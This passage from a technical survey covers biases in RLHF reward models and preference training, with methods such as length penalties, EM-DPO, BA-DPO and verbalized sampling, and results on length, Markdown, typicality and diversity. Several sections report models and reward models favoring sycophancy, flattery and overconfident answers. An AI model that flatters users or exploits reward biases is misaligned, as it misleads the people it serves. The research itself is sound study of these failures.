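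Other studies find that entropy and length rise together. *PEAR* (2025) reports this across several families of reasoning models, and the methods in *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) produced longer answers as entropy recovered during training. *Compress the Easy, Explore the Hard* (2026) tested a method like that of Cheng and colleagues and found that answers sometimes reached the length limit without solving the problem. Difficult problems could cause both higher entropy and longer answers, so these results do not establish that either causes the other.

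In long answers, a token-level bonus may damage the text before it changes the length. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a strong bonus made a model's solutions largely meaningless, possibly because one odd token makes the next more uncertain. In *TRE* (2026), a mild bonus helped when the maximum length was short and hurt when it was long. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) attributes this to the bonus pushing probability toward irrelevant words at every step, an effect that adds up over a long answer.

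### Corrections that create other biases

A developer can instead try to remove the bias from the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models to keep preferring the chosen answer. This lowered the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% and cut the average gap in preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

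Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 23 and 17 points. Disagreement over length fell by 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. Disagreement over lists and flattery rose by about 4 to 5 points, also within the margin. The reward models had not favored lists and flattery more than people did, so training against these features made the models favor them less than people did.

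Newer reward models show the same overcorrection for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on math questions, each with an incorrect answer, a concise correct one and a correct one padded to about 480 words. An older model favored the padded answers. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, penalized padding so much that they more often chose a concise wrong answer over a padded right one. An earlier correction called ODIN mostly shifted the preference from very long answers to medium-length ones, according to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025).

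Fein and colleagues had more success by finding the direction in each reward model's activations that separated padded from concise correct answers, then removing it. This raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%, when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers to each math question. The same technique failed for sycophancy. All five models preferred a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise judge correctly, and the correction could not reduce this without losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

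A length penalty can shorten answers but have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward that subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when they trained without the penalty.

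They argue that the pressure moved from length to confidence. This is plausible, because hedging takes extra words and reward models already score it lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. But the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that it did so by raising confidence.

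A length penalty could also increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 model responses to people on a Reddit forum whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter. In the training experiment, however, sycophancy did not change significantly.

Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss these problems. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. The same corrected reward can work well with one reference model and badly with another, because the optimum depends on both. To detect the difference, a developer has to measure quality and other biases in the trained model's own answers. None of the 30 published studies that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported enough to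 rule out a shift to another bias.

Preference matching uses the size of the score gaps as well as their order, so it is also sensitive to changes that a ranking test cannot detect. If a correction doubled every gap, each ranking would stay the same, but a 60/40 vote would become a 69/31 split in the matched model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the scale of the scores before and after a correction. A developer who wants proportional outputs would also need to check the predicted shares against real votes.

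## Biases that all annotators share and biases that divide them

A length penalty targets a feature that the developer has already identified. Other methods don't require the developer to identify a feature. They model the annotators instead, by sorting them into groups or by training several reward models. These methods can reduce a bias on which the groups disagree, because the opposing preferences offset each other, but they barely reduce a bias that every group shares.

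### A reward for each group

A single reward model can represent a minority's preferences very poorly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 imitate two groups of annotators with conflicting preferences, then trained one reward model on all their choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

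Their method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Finally, it trains one policy, at each step raising the reward of the group with the lowest average. In one test, GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on behalf of each group. The trained model won 58% of the comparisons for the majority group and 56% for the minority. A model trained on a single reward, from data with a 10-to-1 majority, won 56% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so only the 11-point gap for the minority deserves much attention.

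Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) object in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that votes do not determine which group is worst off. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves its votes unchanged but changes how that group compares with the others. Suppose group 1 scores answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0, while group 2 scores them at 0 and 2. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that maximizes the lower of the two groups' average scores gives X two thirds of the time. After 5 is added to group 1's scores, group 2 always has the lower average, so the policy never gives X.

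EM-DPO (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025, *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*) avoids this by using regret, the reward a group loses compared with a policy made for it alone. The added constant cancels, so minimizing the larger regret gives X one third of the time with either set of scores. EM-DPO also groups annotators less rigidly, giving each annotator a probability of belonging to each type. It trains a separate DPO policy for each type on everyone's votes, weighted by those probabilities. In a test with simulated annotators from four countries, the combined policy's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO.

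Shirali and colleagues would instead average the groups' rewards, so that strong preferences count for more than mild ones. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer X by a reward gap of 0.3 and 10% prefer Y by a gap of 4. X wins 52% of the votes, but Y has the higher average reward. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, a model trained on the pooled votes produces X 68% of the time, while one trained on the average reward produces it 21% of the time. However, a developer can't learn that average from anonymous votes, which don't show who holds the strong preferences.

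Minimizing the largest regret of any group ignores how many people each group contains. If 10% of annotators enjoy a demeaning joke as much as the other 90% dislike it, the policy produces the joke half the time, compared with 10% of the time under preference matching. The objective therefore protects a minority's biases as much as its considered opinions. If all groups like flattery, raising any group's reward means more flattery.

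Group distributionally robust optimization (Group-DRO) applies a similar idea to prediction errors by putting more weight on the votes of whichever group the model currently predicts worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this to DPO and adds a setting that balances the worst group's loss against the average loss. A group can be hard to predict because its opinions are unusual or because its members vote carelessly, and it gets the extra weight in either case.

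A developer who doesn't know the groups in advance also has to find them. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that having each person choose between two answers once is not enough to do this, even with infinitely many people. Suppose half of annotators score answers A, B and C at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50/50, as it would if everyone were indifferent. If people instead pick the best of all three, A and C each get 44% and B gets 12%, whereas each would get a third if everyone were indifferent.

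In a test with simulated personalities, two of which had exactly opposite preferences, three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy on those two from 52% and 55% to 58% for both. Models trained on more data with the true personality types reached 76% and 77%, so the third option closed only a small part of the gap.

### Several rewards that match the votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models without grouping annotators. It calls a weighted set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the models that rank one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer that answer. For the 60/40 vote on flattery, models with 60% of the weight would rank the flattering answer higher.

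The developer then trains one policy per reward model and, for each request, can draw a policy at random according to the weights. Even if β is small and each policy always gives the answer its reward model scores highest, the mixture gives the flattering answer 60% of the time. With two possible answers, preference matching produces the same result, so the shared bias persists at the rate annotators voted for it. With more answers, the two methods can differ, because matching every pairwise vote does not guarantee that each answer ranks first in the right share of reward models.

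On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always backs the majority could. This is a weak baseline, because on a 63/37 vote, always backing the majority has a squared error of 0.137, while predicting 50/50 has an error of 0.017. A more useful comparison would be with the vote shares an ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts.

A calibrated set could include a reward model with extreme preferences, but Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can leave out such outliers with limited error. They define a model's disagreement rate as how often it disagrees with a random annotator on a random pair. In a perfectly calibrated set, for any b of at least 2, the models whose disagreement rate is more than b times that of the best possible model hold at most 1 ÷ (b − 1) of the weight. Dropping them produces a typical error (root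 mean square) in the vote shares of no more than the same amount. For example, if the best possible model had a disagreement rate of 8%, models with rates above 88% would hold at most 10% of the weight, and dropping them would produce a typical error of at most 10 percentage points.

This guarantee rules out no reward model when annotators disagree a lot. In MultiPref, a public dataset with about four human votes per pair, an average of 63% of annotators chose the majority's answer. Any reward model therefore disagrees with annotators between 37% and 63% of the time. Even the worst possible model disagrees less than twice as often as the best one, so none counts as an outlier.

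Excluding outlier reward models also does not filter out biases. If demeaning jokes appear in 1% of pairs, a reward model that favors them but otherwise follows the majority disagrees with annotators less than one percentage point more often than the best model does, so it is kept. Because most annotators prefer flattery, a reward model that favors it agrees with them more often, and one that gives it no weight is slightly closer to being an outlier.

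### An experiment with planted biases

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested several of these methods on biases whose size they knew. Their own method, bias-adjusted DPO, requires the developer to declare an attribute that should not affect the choice. It then gives each annotator a bias toward that attribute:

log-odds of choosing answer 1 = reward gap + annotator's bias × attribute difference

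The attribute difference is 1 if only answer 1 has the attribute, −1 if only answer 2 has it, and 0 otherwise. Training estimates the biases together with the policy, and the finished model uses only the policy.

The bias term changes the weight each vote gets in training. Suppose the estimated bias is 1 and the policy still matches the reference model. A vote for the answer with the attribute gets a weight of 0.27, and a vote against it gets 0.73, while DPO would give both 0.5. With a bias of 1, we would expect 73% of votes between otherwise equal answers to favor the attribute. If they do, the total effects of the two kinds of vote cancel out, and the policy does not change.

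For the experiment, they added signatures to answers from an existing preference dataset. The first names came from published lists that code them as woman or man and as Black or white. Sixty simulated annotators, in three classes of 20, then voted based on answer quality and their planted biases. The average bias was about 1 toward woman-coded names and about 1 toward Black-coded names. All three classes favored woman-coded names, but one leaned slightly against Black-coded names, so the racial bias was contested. They chose these leanings arbitrarily, so the leanings are not evidence about real people's prejudices.

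The results for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters were:

| | Woman-coded name | Black-coded name |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 52% |
| DPO | 96% | 99% |
| Group-DRO | 93% | 94% |
| EM-DPO | 92% | 70% |
| BA-DPO, one bias for everyone | 55% | 61% |
| BA-DPO, a bias for each annotator | 54% | 60% |
| Preference matching (calculated, not run) | 72% | 67% |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave similar results, with DPO at 97% and 99%. Across both models, BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of the shift that DPO had caused, while Group-DRO removed 4 to 18%. Group-DRO can only change how much weight each group gets, which does not help when every group has the same bias.

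Ferrara and colleagues ran EM-DPO only on the small model, where it removed 9% of the shift on the shared bias and 61% of the shift on the contested one. The margins of error were 24 and 33 points, so the first effect may be zero and the second is very uncertain. EM-DPO also failed to find the three classes, and assigned 54 to 58 of the 60 annotators to one type. It reduced the contested bias because its final mixture included a policy with the opposite bias. A mixture can look balanced on average even when every policy in it is biased. Ferrara and colleagues used their own implementation of EM-DPO, and another might separate the classes better.

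The last row of the table is a calculation because Ferrara and colleagues did not report a run with exact preference matching. When two copies of an answer differed only in whether the name was Black-coded, the simulated annotators chose the Black-coded one at log-odds of 0.70, or 67% of the time. Exact matching between those two signatures would reproduce that 67%, compared with 99% under DPO and 52% in the reference model. It would remove about two thirds of DPO's shift on the contested bias and about half on the shared one. The model would still be biased for a developer who wanted the signature not to depend on the annotators' tastes.

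The three classes of annotators behind the 67% figure differed widely, choosing the Black-coded name about 91%, 41% and 71% of the time. When BA-DPO estimated a separate bias for each annotator, its estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.98 for race-coded names and 0.95 for gender-coded ones. These estimates help a developer audit the annotators, but they barely improved the trained policy over a single shared bias, because the policy isn't given the annotator's identity and so can't adapt to individual annotators.

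BA-DPO depends much more on the developer declaring every relevant attribute. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only the gender coding of names, the method removed 28% of the shift toward woman-coded names and 1% of the shift toward Black-coded names. The small model had learned to sign with names that were both, so the undeclared bias toward Black-coded names also preserved much of the declared bias toward woman-coded names.

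The measured rates also make the small model look more balanced than its answers would be in practice. They come from the probabilities the model assigned to all 89 names, but developers usually sample in a way that discards unlikely tokens. Under that sampling, 79% of the reference model's signatures were already Black-coded, partly because many of those names start with the same few tokens. The figure was 91% for BA-DPO and close to 100% for DPO, so BA-DPO removed a little under half of DPO's shift toward Black-coded names.

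### Length and Markdown with real annotators

Ferrara and colleagues then used the votes of MultiPref's 227 human annotators. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won 73% of the votes. DPO lengthened the small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 310 to 378. BA-DPO removed about half of each increase, while Group-DRO removed none.

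No answer length is obviously right, so they also checked whether each policy had learned to favor longer answers. They used the reward implied by each policy to predict votes that the policy had not trained on. If a policy has learned to favor longer answers, its predictions should be better on pairs that differ in length than on other pairs. For the small model, this advantage was 13 percentage points under DPO and between 0 and 2 under BA-DPO. A version of DPO with a length penalty shortened answers more, but its advantage was −4 points, which suggests that it had learned to favor shorter answers.

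A policy can have an advantage of zero and still judge quality poorly. In a similar set of runs, the small DPO model predicted 64% of votes on pairs that differed in length and only 52% on the rest. BA-DPO removed the reliance on length, and accuracy on the pairs that differed in length also fell to about 52%, barely better than chance.

DPO had a much smaller effect on the use of Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bullet points. Annotators favored answers with Markdown about as strongly as longer ones, again giving them 73% of the votes. But DPO raised the small model's use of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, with a margin of error of 5 points, and the larger model's from 56% to 57%. Both models still learned some preference for Markdown, since they predicted votes about 7 points better when only one answer used it. BA-DPO removed this advantage in the small model and halved it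 in the larger one.

Standard training at β = 0.1 would reach almost 100% Markdown at its optimum, so these runs stopped far short of it, possibly because the two answers differed in Markdown in only 26% of judgments, compared with 59% for length. Exactly matching the 73% vote would have produced more Markdown than DPO did, though this is again a calculation, and it treats formatting as a choice between two otherwise similar types of answer. A softer objective reduces a bias only if standard training would have pushed it further in practice.

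### What the votes leave open

BA-DPO can estimate how annotators' biases differ, but votes alone do not reveal how biased the annotators are as a group. Suppose annotators A and B compare two copies of an answer, one signed with a woman-coded name and the other with a man-coded name. A chooses the woman-coded signature 82% of the time (log-odds of 1.5) and B chooses it 62% of the time (log-odds of 0.5). Each figure is the sum of whatever the signature really adds to the answer and that annotator's bias. All three of these explanations fit the votes perfectly:

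| What the signature adds | A's bias | B's bias | Unbiased rate, standard training at β = 0.1 | Unbiased rate, preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 99.995% | 73% |

The last two columns give the share of woman-coded signatures that would result if a developer knew the explanation was true, removed the biases and trained from a neutral reference model. A's bias is 1 higher than B's in every row, so we can infer the difference between their biases from the votes, but not whether both annotators are biased or the signature deserves some of the preference it gets.

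Ferrara and colleagues prove that, for any number of annotators, if one set of values and biases fits the votes best, adding any number to the attribute's value and subtracting it from every annotator's bias fits equally well. The votes still determine the differences between annotators' biases as long as a chain of shared comparisons connects the annotators and only one of the two answers in each comparison has the attribute. Hiring more annotators therefore reveals more of these differences but not the level of bias that all annotators share.

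Changing the training objective can't reveal how often the model should choose the woman-coded signature, because the votes are the same in all three rows of the table. In the pooled votes, A and B choose that signature 72% of the time. Standard training at β = 0.1 turns this into nearly 100%, and preference matching leaves it at 72%. An entropy bonus, a different divergence or a mixture of policies would give a different rate, but it would also be the same for all three rows. A very large β gives 50% here, which is right in the first row and wrong in the others.

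Asking the same people again does not help with shared biases either. Saravanan and colleagues propose denoising the votes when people rarely abstain and the same person changes their answer about as often as two people disagree. If everyone chooses the flattering response 60% of the time, this rule would turn that shared bias into a near-certain preference for flattery.

Automated judges can share the annotators' biases too. When they repeatedly approve a label, the label may be right, or the judges may share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with such judges, therefore tracks both explanations and looks for a check that would distinguish them.

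BA-DPO needs a common level, and by default it keeps the reference model's rate. Training starts with every bias estimate at zero and the policy equal to the reference model. The bias estimates learn faster than the policy, so they absorb most of the shared preference before the policy can. How much they absorb depends on the training settings. When Ferrara and colleagues raised the policy's learning rate fourfold in one test, BA-DPO removed 72% and 55% of the shifts instead of 93% and 84%. Like a large β, the default preserves any bias the reference model already has.

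### Information from outside the votes

A developer can set the level of bias common to all annotators by choosing a target rate. For names in a signature, 50% is a natural choice. The 8-billion-parameter DPO model signed with a woman-coded name 96.7% of the time, a log-odds of 3.38. At β = 0.1, reaching 50% requires lowering the reward for such names by 0.1 × 3.38, or 0.34. If every annotator's estimated bias rises by the same amount, the fit to the votes doesn't change.

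Ferrara and colleagues tried this on the small DPO model without annotators. They had the model answer new prompts, made copies of its answers with different names, and trained it on these pairs with a fixed adjustment to the reward. The calculated adjustment brought the rates down only to 74% and 75%, because the short training run did not reach its optimum. After they increased the adjustment to compensate, three runs averaged 50% woman-coded and 47% Black-coded names, with no clear loss of quality. Sampled signatures remained lopsided here too, and in the run they examined, 69% still used names that were both woman-coded and Black-coded.

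Length and formatting have no such target, but votes from people known to be unbiased about the attribute could supply the missing information, because those votes would show what the attribute is worth. The first row of the table would be correct if such a person chose the woman-coded signature half the time, and the second if they chose it 62% of the time.

Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of unbiased judgments but have not tested the idea. It is hard to know who is unbiased, because agreement with other annotators cannot establish it. On a factual question, a developer can check people's choices against the correct answer. When answers differ in length, a developer could have people use each one for a task and measure how well they do. This would show whether the extra words helped without asking anyone which answer they liked.

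## Annotators' preference for familiar text

Checking answers for correctness can also expose a bias that a developer might not think to declare. If annotators tend to choose the more conventionally worded of two equally correct answers, they have what *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls typicality bias, a preference for familiar and predictable text. The researchers expected to find this bias because psychologists have long reported that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily read statements more believable.

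### How strong the preference is

One test for this preference used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. The test used 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. It measured familiarity as the average log-probability per token under a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no chat training.

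Annotators tended to rate the more familiar answer as more helpful. When one answer was one standard deviation more familiar than the other, its odds of getting the higher rating were 1.42 to 1 using one base model and 1.47 to 1 using another. That is about a 59/41 vote, close to the 60/40 vote for flattery in the opening example.

However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A correct answer can be muddled, which makes it less helpful to people and probably also leads a base model to assign it a low probability. Length could also contribute, since later words are usually easier to predict than the first few. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), this problem arose when a story consisting of the word "Silence" scored as extremely surprising. Annotators who simply like longer answers could therefore appear to like familiar ones.

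In a broader check, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four preference datasets and compared the answers' probabilities under five base models. The preferred answer was more probable in 52% to 62% of pairs. The pattern is therefore widespread, but the check did not control for correctness, and GPT-4, not people, labeled one of the datasets. The evidence that preferred answers tend to be more familiar is good, but it is weaker for the claim that people reward familiarity itself.

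### How a small preference narrows the outputs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues model the bias by adding a term to the reward:

reward = true quality + a × ln(reference probability)

Here a is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Standard training multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward ÷ β), and exp(a × ln(reference) ÷ β) is the reference probability to the power a/β. The optimum is therefore

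policy ∝ reference^(1 + a/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

Among equally good answers, the quality term cancels, so the policy would keep the reference model's proportions if there were no bias. The bias raises the exponent on the reference model's probabilities above 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. This happens even if the reward model predicts annotators' choices perfectly.

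Suppose a model can tell four equally funny jokes about coffee, and a is 0.1. Annotators would then choose the most familiar joke over the least familiar one only 53% of the time, but the outputs can still become very narrow:

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Standard training, β = 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0.05% | 0.00002% |
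| SPL, α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Preference matching | 26% | 26% | 25% | 23% |

The HelpSteer regression coefficients, 0.57 and 0.65, apply to the average log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens, so a is the coefficient divided by the number of tokens. For 100-token answers, 0.57 becomes an a of 0.0057, which gives an exponent of 1.06 at β = 0.1. Using 0.57 directly would incorrectly give 6.7.

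An exponent of 1.06 can still matter, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. Annotators favor an answer one standard deviation more familiar than another at odds of 1.42 to 1. Standard training at β = 0.1 raises this to the tenth power, so the bias alone multiplies the familiar answer's odds by about 33.

### When Soft Preference Learning cancels the bias

With the same biased reward, the optimum of SPL, which weights entropy by α and the pull toward the reference model by β, is

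policy ∝ reference^((β + a)/α) × exp(true quality ÷ α)

The exponent on the reference model equals 1 when α = β + a. In the joke example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 meets this condition and restores the original 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Here, a diversity-preserving objective cancels a shared bias instead of diluting it. But the restored distribution is the reference model's own, which already favors some jokes over others.

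The drawback is that SPL also reduces the influence of quality. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer one of two equally familiar answers because it is better. If the reference model gives both the same probability, standard training at β = 0.1 produces the worse one about once in a million answers, while SPL with α = 0.2 produces it about once in a thousand.

A developer could avoid this drawback by leaving α at 0.1 and lowering β to zero, which also makes the exponent 1. The annotators' preference for familiar text would then replace the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. But this fails if the reward model stops giving familiar text higher scores when the policy writes something unlike the reward model's training data.

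Either way, the developer has to know a. If α is 0.2 but a is 0.3, the exponent is 2 and the first joke is back at 53%. If a is zero, the exponent is 0.5, and the policy becomes more spread out than the reference model. The bias also has to be about equally strong everywhere, which is unlikely. If people respond to familiarity per token, as the HelpSteer regression assumes, a is ten times larger for a 50-token answer than for a 500-token one, so no single α can cancel the bias for both.

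For 100-token answers and β = 0.1, the HelpSteer estimate implies a global temperature (α/β) of about 1.06. Slocum and colleagues used a temperature of 2 for their stories about a doctor, which would far overshoot this. Nobody appears to have tested the cancellation in a trained model.

Preference matching reproduces annotators' preference for familiar text at exactly its original strength, because its optimum is reference^a × exp(true quality). In the joke example, this distorts an even split only slightly, and the output is more varied than the reference model's. If a were 1, the output would have the reference model's proportions, and if a were larger, it would be less varied than that.

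### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no training. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, and software can then pick one at random according to those probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request. A request for one joke therefore gets one particular joke, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set.

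They prove that such a set could reproduce the reference model's distribution if the stated probabilities were accurate, which has to be tested empirically. In one encouraging test, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the names of US states, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often each name appears in a large collection of web text.

To test the method on creative writing, they compared it with asking for one answer at a time and with asking for a plain list of five. Diversity in the table is 100 minus the average similarity in meaning between answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality out of 100. The figures are averages over a range of models:

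| | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, one at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Diversity, plain list | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Diversity, verbalized sampling | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Quality, one at a time | 61.9 | 59.3 | 84.0 |
| Quality, plain list | 61.2 | 56.9 | 82.8 |
| Quality, verbalized sampling | 61.0 | 56.5 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling roughly doubled diversity for poems and jokes and lowered quality by one to three points. But the plain list achieved most of the diversity gain, and almost 90% of it for jokes. In human ratings, the list achieved most of the gain only for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. For stories, the list barely raised the rating, from 2.74 to 2.76, while verbalized sampling raised it to 3.06.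 For poems, the ratings were 1.90 one at a time, 2.07 with a list and 2.39 with verbalized sampling.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as or worse than a plain request for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the answers within 100 attempts with a plain prompt and 87% with a verbalized version of it. So whether stated probabilities add much to a request for several answers seems to depend on the task.

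The method also needs a capable model. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' tests. When *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried the published prompt on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model returned lists in which every probability was zero for 46 of 100 tasks.

### How much of the narrowing comes from preferences

Asking a model for several answers could increase diversity whatever caused the narrowing, so the success of verbalized sampling is not evidence that typicality bias was the cause. Comparing a model at successive stages of training is more informative. Zhang, Yu and colleagues did this with a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, asking for one poem at a time. Diversity fell from 45.4 in the base model to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. About 70% of the loss therefore came during supervised fine-tuning,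 before the model had trained on any preference data.

Nik Khah and Bahreini found something similar in stories by two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. They measured how surprising each story was under the other family's base model. Supervised fine-tuning made OLMo 2's stories 9% less surprising and Zephyr's 25% less, and DPO then reversed a little of that drop. However, the DPO stories were less surprising than the earlier ones under each family's own final model, so preference training may have strengthened each family's own style without making the writing more predictable in general.

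They also had the models judge pairs of stories, where any general preference for predictable text learned in preference training should have shown up. No trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out an increase of about five points on the most different pairs.

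Typicality bias may well explain part of the diversity loss during preference training, but it can't explain any loss that occurs earlier. Correcting the preference objective would not restore the diversity lost earlier, because the reference model's outputs are already less varied when preference training begins.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Verbalized sampling works partly because tuned models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

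Across five such tasks, error was measured as the share of probability that would have to move to match the target distribution. Eight ways of asking for one sample at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, had errors of 0.43 to 0.52, while both ways of asking for a description of the distribution had an error of 0.03. The description was an easy test because the prompt had already specified the distribution.

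Their survey experiment is more convincing. They gave GPT-4o 100 opinion questions and compared its answers with those of real American respondents. Simulating 100 people per question, with one call per person, produced an error of 0.46. Asking once for the distribution of public opinion reduced the error to 0.22. When they asked the same simulated person the same question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57% of cases.

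Base models were better at sampling, though still unreliable. In three model families, the average error rose from about 0.2 in the base model to between 0.34 and 0.54 after tuning. For one of the three, Mistral, the developer had publicly described the tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, which is further evidence that preference data are not the only cause. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar failures in a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

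Some of the diversity that seems lost is therefore still available to someone who asks for it. That is useful to a researcher estimating public opinion, but less so to a user who asks an ordinary question and reads one answer. SPL and preference matching are meant to change the distribution that this one answer is drawn from, which verbalized sampling doesn't do.

### Models that vary too much

Tuned models are not always too narrow. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared the similarity between two answers from a model with the similarity between two answers from people. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are more alike than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. They tested two Gemma and two Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical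 ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1.

On programming problems, the typical ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were too similar to one another, while both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than human programmers did. Some of this extra variety may be mistakes, because the human programs were all accepted solutions and the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

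Other comparisons with people also give mixed results. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 at one high-temperature setting used a more even spread of words than people did in a word-association task, but people's sentence completions were more varied. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' answers were more alike than people's in every language it tested except Basque.

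An entropy bonus would take the Qwen models' programs further from the human level of variety. Skobelev and colleagues instead fine-tuned all four models on human answers, which moved the ratios toward 1 from both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer answers sometimes moved a model further from the human level, and the Qwen model that started close to 1 rose to 2.2 on one survey before recovering. The ratio measures only how much answers resemble each other, so a model can match people's variety while favoring different opinions.

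## Disagreement over harm: majority votes and minority judgments

In the opening example, the demeaning joke is a minority taste that most people would rather not see. Suppose instead that 90% of annotators prefer the answer with the joke and 10% object to it, perhaps because the joke is about people like them. With a neutral reference model, standard training at β = 0.1 would produce the joke almost every time, and preference matching would produce it 90% of the time. Matching gives the objectors a tenth of the answers, but they object to the joke in the rest. Proportional outputs therefore help minorities who want their preferred answers to appear some of the time, but do little for those who consider the majority's preferred answers harmful.

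When annotators disagree about harm, the minority may be mistaken, more permissive, or right about a harm the majority missed, and the vote count is the same in all three cases.

### Who is in the minority

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, asked people whether machine-written social media posts would be toxic to the group each post was about. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each of the 6,822 posts, which covered eight groups. Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

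Outsiders more often saw harm that the group did not, rating posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. Always siding with whoever sees harm would therefore overrule some groups on posts about themselves, while siding with the majority would ignore other groups.

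Because the question was about the effect on a particular group, its members probably had better evidence than outsiders, and Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' ratings as the standard. But some of the 27.5% must be due to chance. Agreement among raters was between 0.30 and 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so two panels of three from the same group would also have disagreed fairly often. Chance doesn't explain well, though, why the gap runs in opposite directions for different groups.

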